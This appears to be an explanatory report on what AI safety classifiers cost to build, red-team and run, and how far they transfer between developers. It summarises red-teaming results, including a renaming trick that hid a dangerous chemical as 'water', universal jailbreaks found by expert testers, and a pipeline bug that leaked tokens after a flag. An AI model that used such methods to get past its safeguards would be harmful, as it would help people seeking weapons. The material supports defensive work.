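# Sharing the cost of safety classifiers among AI developers

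## What is a safety classifier, and how can a developer get one?

A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, or both for harmful content, so that the system can block it or escalate it for closer review. The model it protects is called the host model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run classifiers alongside their most capable models, mainly to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

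Much of the cost of a classifier comes before it checks any requests. Someone has to define what counts as harmful, produce training examples, train the model, and pay people to try to get past it. When developers each build their own classifier for the same harms, they each pay for much of the same work. Whether they could share these costs depends first on what a classifier does inside a working system.

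### The path of a request

Suppose a chatbot user asks for help with a failed virus experiment. An input classifier can score the request before the host model writes anything. The score is usually a probability that the text is harmful, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system acts. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false refusals. If the score stays under the threshold, the host model answers, or refuses because it was trained to. An output classifier then scores the answer, sometimes while the host model is still generating it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

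OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation and checks only whether they concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends anything it flags to a second model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the host model's response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. This arrangement is a cascade, in which a classifier that is less expensive to run checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first stage would flag a question about flu vaccines as biology, but the second should allow the response. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check on the host model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate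 check, and then either blocks the answer or resumes it.

Developers handle blocked requests differently. OpenAI withholds the response. It may also put accounts that cross set risk thresholds through deeper automated review, sometimes refer them to a human reviewer, and in serious cases remove their access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and answers the user instead. In May 2025 Anthropic also paired its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones, which run outside the live conversation and look for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

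An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer. A whole-exchange classifier scores both together, which helps when either looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in which one of the more successful tricks was to replace the name of a dangerous chemical with a word like "water". A classifier that saw only the answer would have had little to detect.

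A guard model is a stand-alone classifier, often with published weights, that takes in text or images and can work with any host model. Some guard models are policy-adaptive, meaning they apply a written policy supplied at the time of use instead of a fixed list of harms. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes the host model's internal states as its input, so it works only with that model. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers afresh for each model. Google now runs probes in the public versions of its Gemini models. These probes draw on work by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that pairing probes with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to act as a filter, gave the best accuracy at low cost. Their main experiments covered only cyber misuse and only inputs to the model.

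### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get past that training, and classifiers add a second safeguard. In the classic test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with input and output classifiers blocked over 95%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points with the classifiers, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

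Anthropic also tested the classifiers against determined people, who are harder to stop than synthetic prompts. The classifiers made attacks much more laborious but not impossible. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded, but that prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. In the later public trial, which used eight questions, 339 people attacked the system for a week. It held for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak.

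Refusal training has improved a lot since then. On a set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, with production safeguards off, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.3% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The comparison favours Astra, because the prompts came from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the gain isn't just from memorising answers. One might conclude that classifiers are becoming redundant.

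Classifiers can block harmful requests that the model itself fails to refuse. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, had early access to several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in its screening-evasion benchmark, although earlier checkpoints tested in the same way had refused. Every variant with production safeguards consistently refused the task. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Refusals that developers train into one model can therefore be missing from the next, and in this case the production safeguards still blocked the requests before the problem was fixed. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers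 so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

Keeping safeguards outside the model also has commercial advantages. A developer can change a classifier without changing the host model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had a broad classifier ready but not yet a precise one. It estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained classifier, which in Anthropic's tests reduced the number of biology-related requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Separate safeguards also let a developer sell the same model on two sets of terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model, and the one for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

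### Which developers rely on classifiers

This reliance is fairly new. Until about May 2025, the leading developers maintained that their models had no dangerous biological capabilities, so their case for safety depended little on safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, recounts how that changed within months. Anthropic (with Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (with ChatGPT Agent), Google DeepMind (with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and xAI (with Grok 4) each acknowledged that a model might give real help to extremists seeking biological weapons, and said safeguards made release acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic published an outline of their classifiers and decent evidence of robustness. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its own, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were.

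The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, compared its members' safety frameworks that summer. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists automated monitoring of inputs and outputs as one of the few measures that every member's framework mentions. Only some of the frameworks mention custom-trained classifiers, since a firm can also monitor traffic with keyword filters or a prompted general-purpose model.

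By late 2026 the three largest of these programmes had grown more elaborate. OpenAI runs its two-stage system on all GPT-6 Astra conversations. It launched both GPT-6.2 models on November 17 and rates them High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI activated its biological safeguards for *ChatGPT agent* under the same rating in 2025. Anthropic calls classifiers "one of the core ways" it protects against misuse in biology. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how completely its safeguards cover CBRN misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological harm. *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)*, by the software vendor Future AGI, describes Argon's defence as real-time screening of the conversation for cyber and biological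 misuse.

### What the costs are called

A few terms from economics help describe how developers could share the cost of a classifier. The fixed cost covers writing the policy, producing data, training and testing, and does not depend on how many requests the classifier checks. The running cost grows with the number of requests. The marginal cost is the cost of checking one more request, and the average cost is the total cost divided by the number of requests.

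In this hypothetical example, a classifier has a fixed cost of $10 million, and each developer that uses it checks 10 billion requests a year at $0.0002 each. The figures below are for the first year.

| | One developer alone | Five developers sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, per developer | $10 million | $2 million |
| Running cost, per developer | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total, per developer | $12 million | $4 million |
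| Average cost per request | $0.0012 | $0.0004 |
| Marginal cost per request | $0.0002 | $0.0002 |

Sharing cuts the average cost by two thirds but doesn't change the marginal cost. The whole saving comes from the fixed cost, which is $50 million for five separate classifiers and $10 million for one shared classifier. Real savings will be smaller, because each developer also has an adaptation cost, the cost of making a classifier from elsewhere work with its own model, products and policy. In this example, sharing saves money only if adaptation costs each developer less than $8 million.

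A sunk cost is money that a developer has already spent and cannot get back. If one of the five developers had built its own classifier last year, its $10 million would be gone whether or not it joined the others. It would compare its share of the new classifier's cost, plus the cost of adapting it, only with the future upkeep of the old one, so it might well stay out of an arrangement that it would have welcomed a year earlier. Upkeep can be substantial, though, because fixed costs can recur. Anthropic, for example, went back to the policy, the data and the training within weeks of launch to rebuild its biology classifier.

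### Four ways to get one

A developer can build a classifier in-house, buy classification as a service, adopt a free published model, or pool the work with other developers.

Anthropic's August 2026 update is a good example of the in-house route, in which the developer controls and pays for every step. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content, and added detailed exemptions for benign uses. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research while blocking fewer ordinary questions.

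A developer that buys a classifier leaves most of that work to the supplier. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, for example, describes a cloud service with some filters that customers cannot change and others whose thresholds they can set for common types of harm. The customer avoids most of the fixed cost but gives up most of the control over what the filters block.

A developer that adopts a free model still has work to do. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that adapts to the policy it is given, which it describes as similar to the safety reasoner in its own production system. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that the published version was trained without additional biological or cybersecurity data. Anyone who wants to use it against CBRN misuse has to supply a detailed policy and test how well the model applies it.

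Pooling means that several developers jointly pay for a classifier or for parts of one. For example, they could share test prompts or training examples while each developer trains and runs its own classifier.

Leading AI developers seem to have good reason to pool their work on classifiers, because they are guarding against very similar things. The biological and chemical help that OpenAI restricts for ordinary users includes troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. The dual-use requests that Anthropic diverts from Fable 5 include ones about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The two companies have each written their own rules for largely the same topics and trained their own classifiers to apply them, and Google has developed its own probes for Gemini. Some of this duplication is due to activation probes, because a probe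 for one company's model is useless on another's. But the rules, expert advice and examples of harmful requests don't depend on the inner workings of a particular model, so probes don't explain why each company pays for those separately.

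## What does a classifier cost to build, maintain and run?

No leading AI developer appears to have published the total cost of a safety classifier, so any figure for the cost of duplication is an estimate. Anthropic has published the most information for making one. Its two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025 and January 2026, describe how it built successive versions, who worked on them, how long people spent trying to break them and how much compute each version used. A Constitutional Classifier is a language model that Anthropic retrains to spot harmful content, using examples that another model writes from a list of rules.

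### What a developer pays for before launch

Almost every step has a part that the developer pays for once and a part that comes back.

| Step | One-off cost | Recurring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | First set of rules | Revisions when threats change or the rules block too much |
| Synthetic data | Software that generates the examples | New examples after each revision |
| Training | Training code | Retraining on new data, and a new probe for each host model |
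| Thresholds | Choice of acceptable refusal rate | Recalibration of every new version |
| Red-teaming | Recruitment, rules and grading system | Prizes and staff time for each new round |
| Serving infrastructure | Connecting the classifier to the live product | Maintenance and monitoring |
| Updates | None | Finding weaknesses and repeating the steps above |

Building a classifier starts with writing a list of rules, called a constitution. In the chemical weapons example that Anthropic published in 2025, the list of content to block includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the list of content to allow includes explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained without the list of content to allow is less robust and refuses more harmless requests. Writing the rules takes few people, but they need to know the field. The 2025 paper credits three people with expertise on the areas of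 harm.

To create training examples, Anthropic then prompts a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, to write requests on every topic in the constitution and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples to produce more of them, and automated red-teaming adds simulated attacks. People write very little of this data, although Anthropic did use a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor.

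OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally curated thousands of examples by hand, which can be slow and costly, and had to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changed. Developers who use synthetic data still have to retrain, but producing new examples takes mostly compute. They also need a capable model that will write harmful text on request, which a small developer may not have.

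Training a classifier starts from a model the developer already owns. Anthropic built its deployable 2025 classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and later ones on Claude Haiku 4.5, so it did not have to pay to train a new model from scratch. There is no obvious point at which to stop spending, because larger classifiers, more training data and more varied data generally all improved robustness in Anthropic's tests. A larger classifier also costs more to run.

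Activation probes are much cheaper to train. Anthropic trained one on about a quarter of its dataset and found that more examples didn't help. The difficulty was in the engineering, because saving and reloading the host model's activations took far longer than recomputing them. The team therefore recomputed them during training.

Setting the thresholds takes little money but a lot of realistic traffic. In 2025 Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. For the 2026 system it also ran a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A developer with few users would learn less from such a trial, because refusals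 are rare and measuring their rate takes many conversations.

### What red-teaming costs

Red-teaming is the only step with published prices, and the cash sums are surprisingly small. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme. Its central estimate of the time spent testing is 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is close to the low end. The public trial in February 2025 took roughly another 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. Together that is $150,000 for about 8,400 hours, or around $18 an hour. The rate is low because Anthropic paid mainly for results and most participants won little or nothing.

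Most of the cost of testing came on top of the prize money. Anthropic had to screen 800 applicants, give participants access to the model, build an automated grading system and review 113 reports. It also had help from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, at a price that isn't public.

Anthropic counted 1,736 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts on the final system in the 2026 paper. It raised the top prize to $35,000 but did not publish the total payout. Comparing designs adds to the cost, because a developer also pays to test the ones it rejects. Anthropic had already tested three other designs for the same paper, with almost 1.5 million queries in total.

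Bounty hunters also miss some jailbreaks. In one of those designs, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every target question in full detail, but expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks in it, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also tested various versions for Anthropic. The papers give no price for any of this testing.

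### Fitting the classifier into a live product

A classifier helps only if the product acts on its scores. During the first bounty programme, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error in the system around the classifier. The error let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic concluded that developers need to test the deployed system as well as the classifier. A developer that takes a classifier from elsewhere would still have to pay for that testing.

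The list of contributors to the 2026 paper suggests that fitting a classifier into a large product takes more people than training one. Anthropic credits 14 of the 29 authors with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, three with the exchange and two-stage classifiers, and three with developing the probes, two of whom also worked on infrastructure. These are counts of people, not hours, so someone who helped for a week counts the same as someone who worked on it all year.

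Work on a classifier continues after launch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company regularly upgrades its classifiers. Anthropic also warns that a team that relies only on synthetic tests may overfit its classifier to them, so people have to attack each new version from time to time.

### An illustrative total

As an illustration, if a frontier developer needs the equivalent of 25 full-time staff for one year, and each costs $800,000 in salary, shares and overheads, the build costs $20 million. Both inputs are guesses. The staff number is slightly below the 2026 paper's 29 authors, some of whom were senior managers or part-time contributors. The total is double the round $10 million in the earlier example of five developers sharing a classifier.

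The table shows how far the total moves with other guesses.

| Full-time staff for one year | $400,000 each | $800,000 each | $1.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| 25 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 40 | $16 million | $32 million | $48 million |

The $150,000 in prizes that Anthropic paid in 2025 is less than 1% of the $20 million total. Compute for generating data and training could add more, but neither paper gives a figure for it. If it cost $5 million, the total would rise by a quarter.

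Upkeep could nearly double the cost within three years. If ten of the 25 people stay on to maintain the classifier, they cost $8 million a year, and after three years the developer has spent $36 million instead of $20 million. A company's later classifiers should cost less than its first, because it can reuse the software for generating data, the grading system and most of the serving infrastructure. Anthropic's method makes this reuse fairly easy, since adapting it to a new kind of harm begins with writing a new constitution. A developer without these tools would probably pay more than Anthropic would for the same classifier today.

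### How the running cost fell

A conventional classifier is a language model, so every conversation passes through at least two models. In the deployable 2025 system, two classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve it. Anthropic estimated this figure by applying a cost per token to a random sample of queries from its Claude.ai service and assuming that the classifiers ran efficiently. It also tried three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, and all of them cost more.

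For the 2026 paper, Anthropic compared the compute overhead of four designs on a scale where its older design is 100. The third column below converts those figures into percentages of the host model's compute.

| Design | Relative compute overhead | Added to host model's compute (converted) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
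| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The conversion assumes that the older design still added 23.7% to the host model's compute, so the last system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. That assumption is only roughly right, because the version Anthropic used as its baseline in 2026 had a smaller output classifier than the one in the 2025 paper, and the host models differed from test to test. But *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, gives a similar figure, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage also depends on the host model, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage when it guards a model that needs less compute.

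The overhead of running Anthropic's classifiers rose before it fell. The older design scored answers with a smaller model. Replacing it with a Haiku-sized exchange classifier raised the overhead by half, but red-teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew out answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

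### The arithmetic of a cascade

The cascade brought the cost down by keeping the larger classifier away from most of the traffic. The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one and passes on about 10% of exchanges. If checking one exchange with the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.433 units

The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77% of the spending. Halving its cost would therefore save Anthropic 38%, while halving the share of traffic that it escalates would save only about 12%.

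By this arithmetic, a cascade is 2.3 times cheaper than checking everything with the larger classifier. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier because Anthropic had also moved to newer models and made its software more efficient. Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to the updated larger classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. This is somewhat less than 2.3, perhaps because the inputs are rounded.

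Users don't notice the small classifier's false alarms, so Anthropic could use a weaker and cheaper model for that stage than it would have needed if the classifier refused requests by itself.

### Why probes cost almost nothing

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe. The host model already computes its activations as it writes an answer, so the probe only has to multiply each of them by a weight and add up the results. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, the host model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

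The probe brings the first term of the cascade sum close to zero. In the live trial, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the average cost per exchange was about 0.055 units instead of 0.433. That is nearly eight times lower, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports. Almost all the remaining cost comes from the larger classifier, so a developer can now save money mainly by escalating fewer exchanges.

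How much a developer saves depends on its traffic. On a fixed set of red-teaming conversations, Anthropic found that a probe followed by a separate classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Escalating 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier would cut compute only about 18-fold compared with running it on everything. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did.

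Anthropic found one serious weakness in the probe version in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four designs. At the two-stage cascade's rate, it would have expected between one and two, so the difference is too small to show that the probe version is more robust. But the result makes it unlikely that the system became several times less robust when its compute fell by seven eighths.

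### What false refusals cost

A developer can lose customers if its classifier blocks harmless requests, even though blocking them uses little compute. The prototype in the first bounty programme refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made the product unusable. To reduce refusals, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the 2026 system refuses 0.05% of traffic.

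For a service with 10 billion requests a year, lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% cuts refusals from 38 million to 5 million. If each refusal costs the developer an invented 10 cents in lost business, the yearly cost falls from $3.8 million to $500,000. At $1 each, it falls from $38 million to $5 million, and $38 million is nearly twice the illustrative cost of building the classifier. The true cost is lower because some of the refusals are correct.

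The refusal rate probably fell by less than the 87% Anthropic describes, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the 2026 comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade, which refused 0.036%. Adding the probe saved a great deal of compute but seems to have caused a few more refusals.

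The refusal rate also depends on how much the policy covers. The 0.38-point increase came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons content. When Anthropic used the same method with rules for all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. The 2025 classifiers had a more noticeable effect on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemist would have met far more refusals than average. A developer that sells to laboratories should give refusals more weight than one that sells a general chatbot.

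### Why other published figures are higher

The 0.8% figure is for one efficient system. In January 2026, the month the successor paper appeared, Amodei wrote that classifiers against biological weapons make up close to 5% of total inference costs for some of Anthropic's models, and that this cuts into the company's margins. He didn't explain why this figure is higher. Some models may still have been running an older design, such as the two-stage cascade, which would add about 6.6%. The same classifier would also add a higher percentage to the cost of a model that is cheaper to run.

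OpenAI has reported a still higher figure, as much as 16% of total compute in some launches before October 2025. That compute went to safety reasoning, in which a reasoning model works through a written policy before it classifies content. The figure covers more than weapons, because OpenAI also uses safety reasoning for self-harm and to check images and video while a model generates them. OpenAI says it often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice.

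Some of that compute replaces fixed costs. OpenAI's staff can change the safety reasoner's policy faster than they could retrain a classifier, and they need fewer labelled examples. But the model has to reason about the policy for every check, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI limits the expense by running fast classifiers first, and it sometimes runs the reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still beat the published version of the reasoner. A developer can therefore choose between paying more for training and paying more per request, and paying for training makes more sense as traffic grows.

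### The yearly bill

A small percentage of a very large compute budget can exceed the cost of building the classifier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's filings for its stock market listing, that compute was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of the year.

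*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. According to the research firm Sacra, that was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, so that expense was about $9.9 billion. Anthropic spent more on compute in those three months than in the previous six.

These totals include training and research, but the classifier percentages apply only to inference, the compute used to answer users. The research group Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. Inference was about 40% of the two combined. If that share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $4 billion a quarter on inference, or $16 billion a year.

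That estimate could be far off. The $2.7 billion is itself inferred from a reported gross margin of 40%, meaning serving customers cost 60% of revenue. At the same ratio, serving customers in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so the company must have become more efficient since 2025. The only firm upper limit is total compute expense, which was running at about $40 billion a year.

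| Classifier's share of inference spending | At $2.7 billion a year (2025) | At $16 billion a year (rough estimate for late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $22 million | $130 million |
| 5% | $135 million | $800 million |
| 23.7% | $640 million | $3.8 billion |

Even at 0.8%, the late-2026 bill would be more than six times the illustrative $20 million for building the classifier. At 5% it would be about $200 million a quarter, a noticeable sum for Anthropic, which reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Extra compute has also been expensive. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which Nolan reports "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

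A developer of this size would save far more from a better design than from sharing the cost of building a classifier. Cutting the classifier's running cost from 23.7% to 0.8% of $16 billion a year would save over $3.6 billion annually, while splitting a $20 million build among five developers would save each of them $16 million once. Rivals can already read how Anthropic made this reduction, though they would have to train their own probes.

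For smaller companies, building a classifier can cost much more than running it for a year. If a classifier costs $20 million to build and running it adds 0.8% to inference spending, a year's running cost matches the build cost only when the developer spends $2.5 billion a year on inference. At 5%, the threshold is $400 million. A developer that spends $50 million a year on inference would pay between $400,000 and $2.5 million a year to run the classifier, but building it would cost the equivalent of 40% of a year's inference budget.

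## Can a classifier built for one developer protect another's model?

A developer that spends $50 million a year on inference could save a lot by reusing someone else's classifier, if it works on the developer's own model and traffic. Some parts of a classifier transfer more easily than others, and some that are easy to hand over contain decisions that may not suit the new owner.

| Component | Can another developer use it? | Work left for the new developer |
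|---|---|---|
| Harm definitions | Yes | Deciding where to draw the line for its own users |
| Training data | Yes | Relabelling to fit its policy, and adding examples from its own traffic |
| Test sets | Yes | Running the tests on its own system and deciding which answers are right |
| Classifier that reads text | Yes, with some loss of accuracy | Testing on its own traffic |
| Thresholds | No | Setting them again |
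| Activation probe | Not directly | Retraining it, or translating between the two models |

### Harm definitions

Developers can share a definition of harm without sharing a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced prewritten teen safety policies that other companies can use as prompts for OpenAI's free guard model.

Agreeing on how strict a policy should be is harder. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave the same biology tasks to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the 61 routine tasks, which were adapted from published research. The paper concludes that developers have no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. Some of that spread probably comes from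 crude classifiers rather than policy, because a classifier that can't distinguish vaccine research from dangerous work on viruses will refuse more of both.

Developers can also have good reasons to set different rules. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer chatbot open to anyone should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. The consequences of a flag also differ between developers. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to a weaker model, so a false alarm disrupts its users less than one at OpenAI, which withholds the response. Two companies could agree about which requests are dangerous and still want different rules for the doubtful ones. They could share the expert descriptions of each harm and write their own exemptions.

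### Training data and test sets

A training example consists of a text and a label. The text is equally useful to any developer, but the label depends on a particular policy. Mistral, a French AI developer, ran into this problem when it built Shieldstral, a free guard model released in August 2026. The public datasets it wanted to combine used different harm categories, and some had only the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

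*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes training one classifier on datasets with incompatible categories by turning every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question. A post that one dataset labels as violent becomes a "yes" to "Does this content promote violence?" and a "no" to a question about some other harm that its labels rule out. The team still had to design separate processing rules for each dataset, and it used a language model to remove examples whose labels looked wrong. The resulting training set has 54.1 million samples but fewer distinct texts, because the same text can appear many times with different questions.

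Shared data can even help to train a probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. About 14% of the 52,387 training conversations came from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake, and other models had generated some of the conversations in the dataset. The team ran all the text through Beam and trained the probe on the resulting activations. Another developer could run the same conversations through its own model to train a probe for it.

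The Beam probe kept improving with more data and showed no clear plateau at about a million labelled passages, which is a good argument for pooling data. But the sources were not interchangeable. At its stricter threshold setting, the probe detected 92% of harmful conversations from Reflection's automated red-teaming but only 73% of those from deployment. A developer that trained only on shared synthetic examples would probably get disappointing results on its own users. Real conversations seem to be the most valuable data, but they are also the hardest to share because of privacy.

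Test prompts are easier to share than user conversations, and they are clearly needed. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models from American, European and Asian developers on biology prompts, notes that developers now compete on low false-refusal rates without shared evidence for their claims about scientific tasks. The difficulty is in settling which prompts a model should refuse. Wintermute and colleagues tag each of their tasks with its biosafety level, the type of organism or toxin and the kind of risk, and leave developers to decide how strict to be.

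Their test set also shows why developers may need to share within a closed group. It contains 46 hazardous tasks alongside the routine ones, and they have published only two examples and restrict access to the full set. Publishing the full set would also let developers train on it. Even with a shared test set, each developer would have to test its own deployed system.

### Classifiers that read text, and their thresholds

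A classifier that takes only text as input can check the output of any model. Alfano and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, a cyber policy and asked it to score Beam's conversations. It detected 72.7% of harmful passages, against 93.1% for the purpose-built probe, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The comparison favours the probe, because the same labelling process produced its training data and the test. On isolated requests, rather than long sessions with an AI agent, Kimi K3 and two other general-purpose models did better than the probe when the team allowed few false alarms. A text classifier from elsewhere can give useful protection straight away, but may miss a lot that a classifier trained on the product's own kind of conversation would catch.

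Thresholds are much less portable. On the same model, at the threshold that flagged 5% of harmless validation conversations, the Beam probe flagged 0.56% of sessions in a public collection of ordinary coding work and 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations, a twelvefold difference. A developer that copied another company's threshold could end up with far more false refusals than it expected, or far less protection.

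A threshold also reflects how much a developer minds each kind of mistake. For the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

Google gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. Those weights make sense for a general chatbot, where almost nobody is planning an attack. A company that sells to security professionals would want different weights, because false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which Google weighted least, would affect most of its business.

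### Why a probe works with only one model

A probe's weights are useful only if each of the host model's activations carries the same information as it did when the developer trained the probe. Separately trained models arrange this information differently and often have different numbers of activations.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested the most favourable case for moving a probe from one model to another. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so a probe for one can run on the other without changes, but the transferred probes did no better than chance.

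A probe can stop working even on the model it was built for if the developer updates that model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, rarely hurt the probes' performance much. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Duan counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

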